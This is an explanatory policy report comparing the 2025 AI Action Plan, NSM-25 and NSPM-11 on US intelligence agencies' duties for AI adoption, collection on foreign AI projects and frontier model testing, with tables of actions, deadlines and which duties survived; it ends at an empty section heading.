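# US intelligence agencies under the 2025 AI Action Plan: AI adoption, foreign AI assessment and frontier model testing

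## What did the 2025 AI Action Plan ask of US intelligence agencies?

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July 2025, recommends AI policies for the whole federal government. Most of it deals with industry, energy, trade and science, but a small part concerns the intelligence agencies. The White House wanted them to adopt AI faster, collect intelligence on the most advanced AI projects abroad, and help test frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models) for national security risks. Much of what the agencies have done since is classified, so outsiders have to rely on the orders, agency announcements, and a few audits and press reports.

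### The agencies involved

The US Intelligence Community (IC) consists of 18 agencies, according to Defense One's *Senate confirms Clayton as Trump's next intelligence director* (2026). The CIA runs spies and writes much of the analysis that reaches the president. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) studies foreign militaries, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) interprets imagery, and the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) builds and flies spy satellites.

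The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) heads the intelligence community and is the president's principal adviser on intelligence. According to the *Leadership* page of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the director also oversees the National Intelligence Program, the community's main budget, and "integrates" the agencies' activities. But the DNI shares authority over the DIA, NGA, NRO and NSA with the defense secretary, because all four are part of the Defense Department. This is one reason Defense and ODNI so often appear together in AI policy documents.

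The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and helps protect US national security systems, which are the information systems used for intelligence, cryptology, military command or weapons. These systems have different rules from ordinary federal computers. An AI model that is good at finding software flaws helps the NSA break into foreign networks, but it also threatens the networks the agency helps protect. The NSA's AI Security Center works on defense, covering the security of AI systems and AI-related cyber threats.

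The White House put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in charge of most of the model testing in which intelligence agencies take part. CAISI, called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, tests American and foreign models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department and is not an intelligence agency.

### Recommendations without deadlines

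President Trump called for the Action Plan in an executive order signed on 23 January 2025, and three officials wrote it over the next 180 days. *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists them as Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office; David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, in his other role as national security adviser. The director of national intelligence (DNI) did not sign the plan.

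The plan has no legal force. Breaking Defense, a trade publication, noted that it is not an executive order and only "recommends" actions. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025), described the plan's contents as nonbinding policy goals. A recommendation becomes binding only if an official with the necessary authority turns it into an executive order, a presidential memorandum or a departmental directive.

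According to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025), the executive orders Trump issued with the plan covered the ideological neutrality of language models that agencies buy, faster construction of data centers, and exports of American AI. None of them was about intelligence work.

When the Action Plan came out, intelligence agencies were already under binding orders on AI from NSM-25, President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024. NSM-25 stayed in force until June 2026, when Trump replaced it with his own memorandum, NSPM-11. The Action Plan doesn't mention NSM-25, so for more than ten months the agencies had both Biden's orders and Trump's recommendations, with no guidance in the plan on how to fit them together.

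Many of the plan's actions name a lead department, but others list several bodies without putting any in charge. The actions have no due dates, though a few include a frequency. CAISI should convene meetings on AI evaluation at least twice a year, and the Defense Department should "regularly" update certain assessments. Akin reported that White House officials expected to carry out the plan's policies within six to twelve months, which would have meant by July 2026 at the latest.

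Counts of the plan's actions differ. The law firm Katten put the number at over 90 in *White House Reveals AI Action Plan* (2025), while the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, counted 103 in its review, *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). Some bullet points contain more than one action, and one of them, on building national security evaluations, appears word for word on both page 22 and page 23.

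### The intelligence actions

Nine actions in the White House text mention the IC or ODNI by name. The table lists these, and four others that cover intelligence agencies through broader wording, such as "all Federal agencies" or "national security agencies".

| Action | Page | Lead | Partners | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Defense–IC assessments of AI adoption at home and abroad | 5–6 | Defense | ODNI | regularly update |
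| Intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects | 6 | none | IC, Energy, CAISI, National Security Council, White House science office | prioritize, collect, distribute |
| Staff access to frontier language models | 11 | none | all federal agencies | mandate |
| Protection of American AI developers | 12 | Defense, Homeland Security, CAISI, "other appropriate members of the IC" | leading AI developers | collaborate |
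| Technical standards for high-security data centers | 16 | Defense, IC, National Security Council, NIST with CAISI | industry, federally funded research centers | create |
| Defense's own responsible-AI and generative-AI frameworks | 18 | Defense | NIST, ODNI | continue to refine |
| IC Standard on AI Assurance | 18 | ODNI | Defense, CAISI | publish |
| Sharing of AI vulnerability information | 19 | Defense, Homeland Security, ODNI | science office, National Security Council, budget office, National Cyber Director | encourage |
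| Enforcement of chip export controls | 21 | Commerce | IC officials | establish, collaborate |
| Tests of frontier models for national security risks | 22 | CAISI | AI developers, agencies expert in cyber and in chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons | evaluate |
| Tests of adversaries' AI systems | 22 | CAISI | "national security agencies" | evaluate, assess |
| National security evaluations | 22, 23 | none | CAISI, "national security agencies", research institutions | build, maintain, update |
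| Recruitment of leading AI researchers | 22 | none | NIST, CAISI, Energy, Defense, IC | prioritize |

The plan's most obvious intelligence task is in a single sentence on page 6, where the White House recommends that the government prioritize gathering intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that could affect national security and sharing it with the officials who need it. The sentence names no country, although China is plainly the main concern elsewhere in the plan, and it doesn't define what makes a project important enough. Five bodies share the job. The combination makes sense because intelligence agencies can collect the information, while some of the people best able to judge what a foreign training run means work at CAISI or the Energy Department's laboratories. But no one leads the work, which makes it hard to hold anyone responsible, and the secrecy of the results makes it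 harder.

The item just before it, on pages 5 and 6, is more structured. It builds on net assessment, a Pentagon term for a side-by-side comparison of one's own strengths and weaknesses with those of rivals. The comparison covers only how far the national security establishments of the United States, its competitors and its adversaries have adopted AI tools, not who has the best model. Defense and the IC are then supposed to use the findings to adjust their own adoption programs. This is the only place in the plan that specifically addresses the IC's adoption of AI, but a reader looking for intelligence policy could easily miss it because it sits under a heading about slow adoption in sectors such as healthcare.

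Several other actions concern security. One, on page 12, is to help American AI companies defend their technology against hackers and insiders. The phrase "other appropriate members of the IC" directly follows CAISI there, as if CAISI were a member too, but this seems most likely to be loose drafting. Another, on page 16, is to build data centers that can withstand attack by the most capable foreign states, because agencies will probably run AI on some of the government's most sensitive data. A related recommendation, not assigned to any agency, is to move more AI work onto classified computing systems. A third action, on page 19, is to get agencies to share what they learn about weaknesses in AI systems, as part of carrying out an existing executive order on cybersecurity.

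The United States restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips, but smugglers divert some of them through third countries. Under the export item on page 21, Commerce would work with IC officials to watch for countries or regions where this happens, then increase its checks on buyers there, particularly in places where it has no export control officer.

ODNI has sole charge of only one action, the assurance standard, which would set out how intelligence agencies establish that an AI system is fit to use. It shares the lead on vulnerability information with two much larger departments, and has a lesser role than the Defense Department in the other two actions that name it. The Defense Department, by comparison, appears in about 19 actions, according to Breaking Defense.

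The wording of each task matters as well as which agency leads it, because some tasks are easier to verify than others. An outsider can check whether ODNI has published a standard, but it is much harder to tell whether three departments have "encouraged" information sharing, or what failing to do so would look like.

The White House plan has no action specifically on intelligence analysis, the work of turning collected information into judgments for policymakers. It has a separate heading for the Defense Department's adoption of AI, with five actions that range from workforce training to a list of workflows for automation, but no such heading for the intelligence community. The closest statement is in the passage on data centers, which describes AI systems as "particularly well-suited to processing raw intelligence data today". Processing means the steps before analysis, such as translating,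 transcribing and sorting. The plan does not address the harder question of whether an analyst should let a language model weigh conflicting reports or draft the judgment itself.

The general recommendation on page 11 applies to analysts, as it calls for a mandate that every federal agency give access to frontier language models, and training in their use, to all employees whose work could benefit. On its face, this includes the CIA. However, the recommendation includes the qualifier "to the maximum extent practicable", and the passage does not address classified networks, where much intelligence work takes place and where buying a commercial model does not by itself make it available. The White House also recommends this mandate but does not issue it.

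### Three meanings of "assessment"

The 2025 AI Action Plan, like people in the field, uses "assessment" and "evaluation" for three different activities. Confusing them leads to mistakes, such as treating a published test of a Chinese model as evidence that intelligence agencies are keeping up with Chinese laboratories.

One activity is assessing rivals' AI programs, which is ordinary intelligence work. Analysts use intercepted messages, human sources, trade data and published papers to judge how many chips a foreign laboratory has, what it is trying to build, and which parts of its country's military already use its work. Their judgments may be wrong. The joint assessments on pages 5 and 6 are an example of this activity.

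Testing models for dangerous abilities is closer to laboratory work. Testers get access to a model and measure whether it can, for instance, break into a computer network or help someone make a biological weapon. Most of page 22 is about this testing. The White House argues there for testing American models in particular because the United States leads in AI, so the risks in its frontier models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have. By that reasoning, testing a domestic model also helps predict the risks of foreign ones, though the prediction depends on rivals following the same path some way behind.

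The remaining activity, often called assurance, is testing whether a tool does a particular job well enough before an agency uses it. A translation tool that sometimes drops the word "not" would be useless to an intelligence officer, even though it would pose no danger to the public. On page 10, the White House recommends that NIST publish guidelines to help agencies run their own evaluations of this kind, and ODNI's assurance standard on page 18 has the same purpose.

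One of CAISI's assignments on page 22 overlaps with the net assessments that Defense and the IC are to produce. CAISI is to look for backdoors and other malicious behavior in adversaries' AI systems that American businesses use, which it can do by testing them. The same action also covers the adoption of foreign AI systems and "the state of international AI competition", which nobody can learn by running a model. The net assessments are to cover much the same subject, but mostly in secret, while CAISI works mostly in public. The plan contains no arrangement for comparing their answers.

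### The tally after one year

The most systematic public check on the plan so far is the Wilson Center's audit, which gives the position as of 27 August 2026.

| Status | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Completed | 7 |
| Partially implemented | 54 |
| In progress | 9 |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 |
| Total | 103 |

The auditors gave credit only for what public evidence could confirm. They counted a recommendation as complete once the administration had produced a public administrative output, even if it had not yet achieved anything. Most of the evidence they found consists of guidance, requests for information, task forces, program announcements and similar outputs. Seven completions in thirteen months is well short of what officials had predicted, but the 54 partial completions show that agencies did not abandon the plan.

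The tally is a poor measure of progress on the intelligence actions. Its totals do not show which categories those actions fall into. The IC would normally keep any large increase in its collection on foreign AI laboratories secret, so the recommendation on page 6 would be among the 33 that outsiders cannot verify whether the IC had acted on it or done nothing. A high share of unverifiable items is therefore weak evidence of neglect in this area, though it might be fairly strong evidence in an area such as workforce training.

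On national security in general, the Wilson Center found its strongest public evidence in CAISI's evaluations and two presidential memoranda, NSPM-11 and NSPM-12. CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, has published tests of Chinese models, and NSPM-12 covers cloud security and cyber governance for national security systems. These sources contain much more about what intelligence agencies must now do than about what they have done. The Wilson Center adds that the public record does not yet show how agencies use CAISI's findings in their decisions.

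### Who has led the Intelligence Community

ODNI's leadership changed twice in the plan's first thirteen months. Tulsi Gabbard, who became DNI in February 2025, announced her resignation in May 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *Tulsi Gabbard resigns as top US intelligence official* (2026). She cited her husband's cancer, and her letter gave 30 June as her last day, according to the Associated Press' *Tulsi Gabbard resigns as Trump's national intelligence director* (2026). Bill Pulte then ran the office as acting director. Defense One reported that he cut its staff and that his leadership alarmed Democrats and disrupted efforts to renew a major foreign surveillance program. These events are unlikely to have helped ODNI in its coordinating role.

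The Senate confirmed Jay Clayton as Gabbard's permanent successor in late July, by 51 to 47. He took the oath on 3 August, according to ODNI's *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence* (2026). Clayton, a lawyer, had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission and then served as chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan.

Two months later, on 4 October 2026, Trump gave Clayton a second job leading a new task force on AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal AI task force* (2026). It is called the "Super Intelligence Force" because Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence", not because of how capable the systems are. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's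 personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, described the new role as leading broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy.

That is an unusual assignment for the head of the Intelligence Community, and it does not come from the Action Plan, which gave his office sole charge of one technical standard. The White House had lost some of its AI staff by then. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Sacks, one of the plan's three authors, had left his post earlier in 2026 to join the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

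The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which started a 120-day window for working out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force's members agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the advisory council that Sacks had joined. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability".

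In addition to serving as chair, Clayton will run a working group with Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, on the voluntary accord that AI executives signed at the White House in September, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Michael will build a system through which AI companies give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and similar problems. The first meeting took up no new laws or rules. Clayton's group has concentrated on using current law to make AI companies behave responsibly, according to *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026). The 120 days, counted from the first meeting, end on 12 February 2027.

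## What had the 2024 memorandum ordered intelligence agencies to do?

President Biden signed NSM-25 on 24 October 2024, nine months before the Action Plan came out. He had called for such a memorandum a year earlier in Executive Order 14110, his main order on AI, and NSM-25 cites that order in its first sentence. Trump revoked the executive order on his first day back in office but did not revoke the memorandum.

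Shaw (2025), in *The National Security Memo on AI*, counted more than 80 tasks that NSM-25 required agencies to complete. But the memorandum gave outsiders no right to sue, so only the White House could act on a missed deadline.

### Fourteen deadlines

The public text of the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives deadlines in days. The following calendar lists the deadlines, counted from the signing date, for the orders that name intelligence agencies, alone or with others.

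| Due | Days | Task | Responsible | Section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 November 2024 | 30 | Working group on buying AI | Defense, ODNI | 4.1(e)(i) |
| 8 December 2024 | 45 | AI National Security Coordination Group | Chief AI officers of 11 bodies | 6(b)(ii) |
| 22 January 2025 | 90 | Review of intelligence priorities | National Security Council staff, ODNI | 3.2(b)(i) |
| 22 January 2025 | 90 | Committee on AI talent | Coordination Group | 6(b)(iii) |
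| 21 February 2025 | 120 | Classified tests of models' offensive cyber ability | NSA, with AISI | 3.3(f)(ii) |
| 21 February 2025 | 120 | Tests for nuclear and radiological risks | Energy, with AISI and NSA | 3.3(f)(iii) |
| 21 February 2025 | 120 | Plans for AI training of staff | IC agencies and five departments | 4.1(c)(ii) |
| 23 March 2025 | 150 | Study of joint AI development with allies | Defense, with State and ODNI | 4.1(i)(i) |
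| 23 March 2025 | 150 | Minimum cybersecurity guidance for AI in national security systems | NSA director | 4.2(e)(ii)(J) |
| 22 April 2025 | 180 | List of critical points in the AI supply chain | ODNI, with five departments and other IC agencies | 3.2(b)(ii) |
| 22 April 2025 | 180 | Guidance on AI governance and risk for all 18 IC agencies | ODNI | 4.2(g)(i) |
| 22 May 2025 | 210 | Recommendations on purchasing rules | Defense–ODNI working group | 4.1(e)(ii) |
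| 21 July 2025 | 270 | First annual report to the president | ODNI, with CIA, NSA, DIA and NGA | 6(b)(i) |
| 24 October 2025 | 365 | First annual report on shared AI systems | Coordination Group | 6(b)(iv) |

Only the first two dates fell before Trump took office on 20 January 2025. In Roll Call's *Biden’s AI national security memo calls for heavy lift* (2024), the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz said the tasks and deadlines reflected several months of discussion among agencies. Many of the leaders who took part had left by the time the work was due.

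The memorandum ordered ODNI and the National Security Council staff to review the two documents that set the IC's priorities for collection and analysis. They had to recommend changes that would help agencies spot foreign intelligence threats to American AI and related industries, such as chipmaking. The assignment was defensive and dealt much more with who might be stealing from American laboratories than with how good foreign laboratories were.

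For the supply chain list, ODNI had to identify the points on which AI development depends and the most plausible ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise them. Agencies then had to continually reduce those risks. Shaw pointed out that this work could also help the United States make better use of its own supply chain advantages, for example through export controls.

Through the working group on purchasing, Defense and ODNI were to propose rules to speed up AI purchases, measure the safety of what agencies bought, let agencies share systems, and open contracts to companies without experienced contracting teams. Their recommendations would go to the council that writes federal purchasing rules, which only had to "consider" proposing amendments.

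### Continuing duties

Many other orders had no due date. Section 4.1(g) required the Defense Department and the IC to review their legal, privacy and compliance policies, taking eight listed subjects into account. One was "threats to analytic integrity when employing AI tools". The White House didn't define the phrase, but a plausible example is an analyst who accepts a model's summary without noticing that it leaves out a dissenting report. The other subjects included inaccurate outputs, models trained on Americans' personal information, and the difficulty of using AI across separate levels of classification. The Justice Department was to write guidance on the constitutional questions.

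Section 3.3(h) directed ODNI, the NSA and the NGA, along with several departments, to prioritize research on AI safety and trustworthiness. Suggested topics included interpretability (working out how a model arrives at its outputs) and detecting synthetic images. A companion order on the security and reliability of AI systems called for the NSA's AI Security Center to help publish unclassified guidance on known weaknesses. Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2024), in *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government’s Role in AI Development*, noted that the White House had left "AI trustworthiness" undefined, so each agency could set its own minimum standard.

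When the IC built or renovated computing facilities, the memorandum required it to consider whether they should be able to run frontier models for intelligence analysis. The IC also had to reconsider how it redacted and declassified documents, because AI systems had already proved able to extract hidden information from redacted and anonymized data.

The phrase "as appropriate" appears throughout these orders, so an agency could do very little and still comply. This makes the orders harder to judge than the tasks with deadlines.

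### Who would test what

Biden divided the testing of frontier models by subject and by whether the tests were classified. AISI (the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI) would lead voluntary, unclassified tests before models were released, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and a model's ability to act on its own. AISI would also be the main point of contact for AI companies.

The NSA's AI Security Center was to build classified tests of whether a model could detect, create or worsen offensive cyber threats. A classified test can draw on attack methods and threat reports that the NSA would not show to a company. The Energy Department, acting mainly through its nuclear security agency, would lead both classified and unclassified testing for nuclear and radiological risks. Classified testing for chemical and biological weapons risks was less developed. Biden asked for a roadmap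 within 210 days and a pilot project at the Energy Department within 270.

Agencies had to send their results to AISI within 30 days of finishing a test, as far as classification rules allowed. If an agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, AISI would tell the developer. It is unclear how much of a classified NSA finding could reach a company this way.

Testing depended on the companies' cooperation, because nothing in the memorandum's public text let the NSA demand an unreleased model to run its test on. AISI had 180 days both to attempt tests of at least two unreleased models and to issue guidance on how to test. John Miller of ITI, a technology trade group, told Roll Call that the testing deadline was feasible but questioned how the two deadlines would fit together.

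Section 3.3(d) left each agency to decide whether an AI system was fit for its own national security work, and kept AISI out of those decisions.

### Officers, reports and the classified annex

Section 4.2 required every IC agency to have a chief AI officer, a governance board of senior officials, and an annual inventory of its "high-impact" uses of AI. A governance framework published with the memorandum contained the detailed restrictions. The chief AI officers of ODNI, the CIA, the DIA, the NSA and the NGA would join officers from six other bodies on a new Coordination Group, co-chaired by ODNI and the Defense Department.

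The annual reports were the main check on whether agencies had obeyed. ODNI had to give the president a detailed account of the IC's work on every assignment, then another each year for at least five years. The CIA, NSA, DIA and NGA would write their own reports, which ODNI had to attach in full, so it could not play down an agency's poor results in a summary. The first reports were due two days before the White House published the Action Plan. The White House did not order anyone to make the reports public.

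They also had to cover the memorandum's classified annex. The public text describes the annex in one sentence, as dealing with additional sensitive issues, including countering adversaries' use of AI. If Biden gave orders to collect intelligence on particular foreign AI programs, they are most likely in the annex. Any list of NSM-25's intelligence tasks, including the table above, is therefore incomplete.

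### What agencies are known to have finished

The most substantial public result is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive that binds the whole intelligence community (IC). Avril Haines, Biden's DNI, signed it on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration and about three months before the deadline for IC guidance. It requires each agency to name a chief AI officer within 30 days, enter its models in a common registry, and follow the minimum risk practices set under NSM-25. It seems to meet most of section 4.2(g)(i), although Haines left some of the harder parts for later, such as guidance on AI that analyzes Americans' data.

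In August 2024, two months before Biden signed NSM-25, John Beieler, the intelligence community's AI chief, told The Washington Times (2024) that the directive was already in progress, so the memorandum was not solely responsible for it.

According to Hunton's *Agencies Focus on National Security and AI Directives Pursuant to Executive Orders*, ODNI also released interim guidance in late November 2024 on how agencies may acquire and use foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products. The summary in AGORA's *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance* mentions lawful acquisition, safeguards for information about Americans, and regular reviews. These topics overlap with the policy reviews in section 4.1(g) but fall well short of covering all eight subjects.

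AISI set up a joint taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which the Department of Energy (2024) announced on 20 November 2024. The NSA was one of its first members. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which also takes part, linked the taskforce to NSM-25 in its announcement (PNNL, 2024). TRAINS continued after the change of administration and had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

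Biden's 2024 memorandum required the NSA to have classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities ready by February 2025, but the agency does not appear to have announced them. In June 2026, Trump ordered the NSA to "develop and maintain" a classified process for measuring these abilities, Breaking Defense reported. The NSA may have missed Biden's deadline, or it may have had working tests and Trump wanted a more formal process with a threshold.

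The AI Security Center published the kind of unclassified guidance that section 3.3(h) called for. The NSA lists joint advice, released on 22 May 2025, on securing the data used to train and run AI systems. On 3 December 2025, the agency and other bodies issued principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. Both came out under Trump, while NSM-25 was still in force, but the memorandum may have had no influence on them, since the NSA routinely publishes security advice.

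There seems to be no public record of whether most of the other deadlines were met. Shaw only predicted that the White House would finish the review of intelligence priorities before the inauguration. No agency appears to have announced the supply chain list, the purchasing recommendations or the first annual reports. This is only weak evidence that the work stopped, because agencies would keep most of the unannounced documents to themselves, while most of the known results are documents they would publish anyway.

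### In force but under review

Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), written after the 2024 election, said that Trump might rescind, replace or keep NSM-25. For more than sixteen months he took no formal action on it, which left it in place.

On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). This did not cancel NSM-25, a separate presidential directive. But section 3(c) of the new order required the national security adviser to review every national security memorandum from the Biden years and to recommend by 6 March, 45 days later, which ones to rescind.

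A second review began three days later. Trump's Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), directed his science adviser, his AI and crypto adviser and his national security adviser to examine everything done under Executive Order 14110 and identify anything that might obstruct American dominance in AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* concluded that the review covered NSM-25. It suggested that Trump might keep most of the memorandum but cut its regulatory or reporting requirements, replace it, or repeal it without replacing it.

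They also described the review as lasting 180 days, but that deadline in the order applies to the Action Plan. The review had to start "immediately" and had no end date. Agency heads could suspend or rescind only their own agencies' actions, so rescinding a presidential memorandum needed a decision from the president.

The holders of the same three posts wrote the Action Plan, which makes its silence about NSM-25 harder to explain as an oversight.

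No official appears to have said publicly what either review concluded about NSM-25. The best clue from early 2025 is that Trump left it out of the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, which revoked 18 more Biden-era actions on 14 March, eight days after the national security adviser's recommendations were due. Those 18 included two national security memoranda, on the foreign policy workforce and on arms transfers. The law firm WilmerHale treated NSM-25 as still in effect in *Assessing Throughlines in the Trump Administration’s AI Regulatory Approach*, published on 2 April 2025, and a speaker on Just Security's *Trump's AI Strategy Takes Shape* made the same point that spring.

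The civilian rules changed much faster. On 3 April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget issued *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which replaced Biden's guidance on AI in ordinary federal agencies. Intelligence agencies still had a national security framework written to accompany the old guidance, although Biden had wanted the framework to match that guidance and any successor as closely as possible.

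After Trump took office, ODNI amended its directive ICD 505 to reflect his orders on diversity programs and his revocation of Biden's orders. The amended directive still referred to NSM-25, which might mean ODNI considered the memorandum binding. But it also still referred to Executive Order 14110, which Trump had definitely revoked, so ODNI may simply have edited the directive lightly.

Even if the memorandum was formally still in force, agencies may have stopped following its orders. Shaw had pointed out before the inauguration that a president can tell agency heads to stop carrying out parts of a memorandum without issuing any document. It is not publicly known whether Trump did so.

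Trump ended the uncertainty on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Section 3(f) rescinds and replaces NSM-25 "and associated guidance" but does not list that guidance. ICD 505 may not be covered, because it rests partly on the National Security Act and other authorities that NSPM-11 did not repeal.

The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), called NSM-25 outdated and said it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". This probably refers to discrimination and bias, which NSM-25 listed among nine risks that agencies had to manage and which Shaw had predicted would be dropped first. NSPM-11 itself criticizes "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations, and NSM-25's boards, inventories, waivers and annual reports lend that some support. There is less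 support for NSPM-11's claim that those administrations fostered dependence on single vendors, since Biden's memorandum told Defense and ODNI to seek a wide range of AI systems and make it easier for new companies to compete.

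## Which of the 2024 orders were kept, changed or dropped?

Trump never published a list of the Biden AI orders he meant to keep. The Action Plan mentions Executive Order 14110, which Trump had already revoked, but not NSM-25, which was still in force. NSPM-11 mentions NSM-25 once, to rescind it, and doesn't mention the Action Plan. The only way to find out what survived is to check each of Biden's orders for an equivalent in the later documents.

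The plan builds on work done under NSM-25 in one place. It recommends that ODNI publish its assurance standard under ICD 505, the Biden-era directive that applies NSM-25's risk practices, but it doesn't mention NSM-25 by name.

### The three documents compared

The table groups the main duties that NSM-25's public text gave intelligence agencies into 21 rows, then adds six that first appeared under Trump. "Kept" means the duty is much the same, and "changed" means it has a different leader, scope or method. "Restored" marks a duty that was missing from the plan and returned in NSPM-11, though often in another form.

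| Duty | NSM-25 (October 2024) | Action Plan (July 2025) | NSPM-11 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for frontier AI | consider it when building (3.1(e)(i)) | changed: standards for secure data centers (p. 16) | changed: roadmap in 90 days (4(b)) |
| Protection of American AI companies | stated as policy (3.2(a)) | kept (p. 12) | changed: partnerships in 120 days (4(c)) |
| Review of intelligence priorities | 90 days (3.2(b)(i)) | absent | absent |
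| List of weak points in the AI supply chain | 180 days (3.2(b)(ii)) | absent | absent |
| Sharing of test results with AISI | 30 days after each test (3.3(f)(i)) | absent | absent |
| Classified cyber tests of models | NSA, 120 days (3.3(f)(ii)) | changed: CAISI leads (p. 22) | absent |
| Nuclear and radiological tests of models | Energy, with AISI and NSA, 120 days (3.3(f)(iii)) | changed: CAISI leads (p. 22) | absent |
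| Research on safe and secure AI | ODNI, NSA, NGA and others (3.3(h)) | changed: the Pentagon's research agency leads (p. 9) | kept (5(d)) |
| Public advice on AI vulnerabilities | NSA and others (3.3(h)(ii)) | changed: agencies share information (p. 19) | changed: optional sharing with companies (4(c)) |
| Review of declassification rules | no date (3.3(i)) | absent | absent |
| Hiring of AI staff | no date (4.1(c)(i)) | changed: leading researchers (p. 22) | kept (5(a)) |
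| Training of staff | plans in 120 days (4.1(c)(ii)) | changed: all federal agencies (p. 11) | changed: joint curriculum in 120 days (5(c)) |
| Procurement | working group in 30 days, advice in 210 (4.1(e)) | absent | restored: new processes in 120 days (4(a)) |
| Legal, privacy and compliance reviews | eight subjects, no date (4.1(g)) | absent | restored: general policy update, no list of subjects (3(e)) |
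| AI development with allies | study in 150 days (4.1(i)) | absent | absent |
| Shared AI systems | guidance and yearly report (4.1(k), 6(b)(iv)) | absent | restored: data and model exchanges in 120 days (4(f)) |
| Governance framework and ODNI guidance | guidance in 180 days (4.2(e), 4.2(g)) | absent | restored: policy in 90 days, contents open (3(c)) |
| Minimum cybersecurity rules for AI | NSA, 150 days (4.2(e)(ii)(J)) | absent | restored: baseline practices in 120 days (5(e)) |
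| Tests of whether AI is fit for use | each agency (3.3(d)) | changed: ODNI standard (p. 18) | changed: standard methods in 120 days (5(f)) |
| Coordination Group | 45 days (6(b)(ii)) | absent | absent |
| Annual reports to the president | 270 days, then yearly (6(b)(i)) | absent | absent |
| Intelligence on foreign AI projects | absent | new (p. 6) | changed: DNI leads (4(e)) |
| Joint assessments of AI adoption | absent | new (pp. 5–6) | absent |
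| Help with chip export enforcement | absent | new (p. 21) | absent |
| Tests of adversaries' AI systems | absent | new (p. 22) | absent |
| Reserve of outside AI experts | absent | absent | new (5(b)) |
| Ending of contracts with uncooperative vendors | absent | absent | new (3(b)) |

Of the 21 duties in Biden's 2024 orders, the AI Action Plan kept one, changed eight and left out 12. NSPM-11 kept two, changed five, restored five and left out nine. Splitting or merging the duties differently would change these counts somewhat.

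"Absent" also means something different in each column. The plan could not cancel an order, so ODNI still had to produce Biden's supply chain list after July 2025 even though the plan didn't mention it. Since 5 June 2026, NSM-25 has no longer required the nine duties absent from NSPM-11, and agencies have to continue them only if another law or directive requires it.

Two of the nine are the tests of dangerous abilities, which Trump had at least partly addressed three days before NSPM-11. His executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary regime for the most advanced models, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), and put the NSA in charge of its classified cyber measurements. The absence of these tests from NSPM-11 therefore doesn't mean Trump gave up on cyber testing.

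### From guarding American AI to watching foreign AI

Section 3.2 of NSM-25 is titled "Protecting United States AI from Foreign Intelligence Threats". The priorities review and the supply chain list both served that purpose. For the same reason, the committee that screens foreign investment had to consider whether a deal would give foreigners access to American training techniques. All of this is counterintelligence work, which involves identifying what the United States has and who might take it.

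The recommendation on page 6 of Trump's Action Plan focuses on foreign AI. An officer following it might try to find out how much computing power a foreign laboratory had bought, whereas under Biden's orders the officer might have looked for a foreign service trying to recruit an engineer at an American laboratory. The plan now covers guarding American AI only in an item on page 12 about helping developers protect their technology, and that item doesn't name ODNI.

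Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) described Trump's memorandum, NSPM-11, as an attempt to speed up government use of AI while hardening the systems against foreign theft and manipulation. Four officials, including the DNI and the NSA director, must form partnerships with willing companies. They may offer help such as threat intelligence, staff vetting, better data center security and joint red-team exercises, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses.

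These partnerships also cover distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another to reproduce its abilities. NSM-25's public text dealt more with the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training data and code. A rival can distill a model without any of those files by sending it many questions and collecting the answers.

The DNI also became responsible for collection on foreign AI, which the plan had failed to assign to anyone. But the order, in section 4(e), has no deadline.

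### What the plan left out

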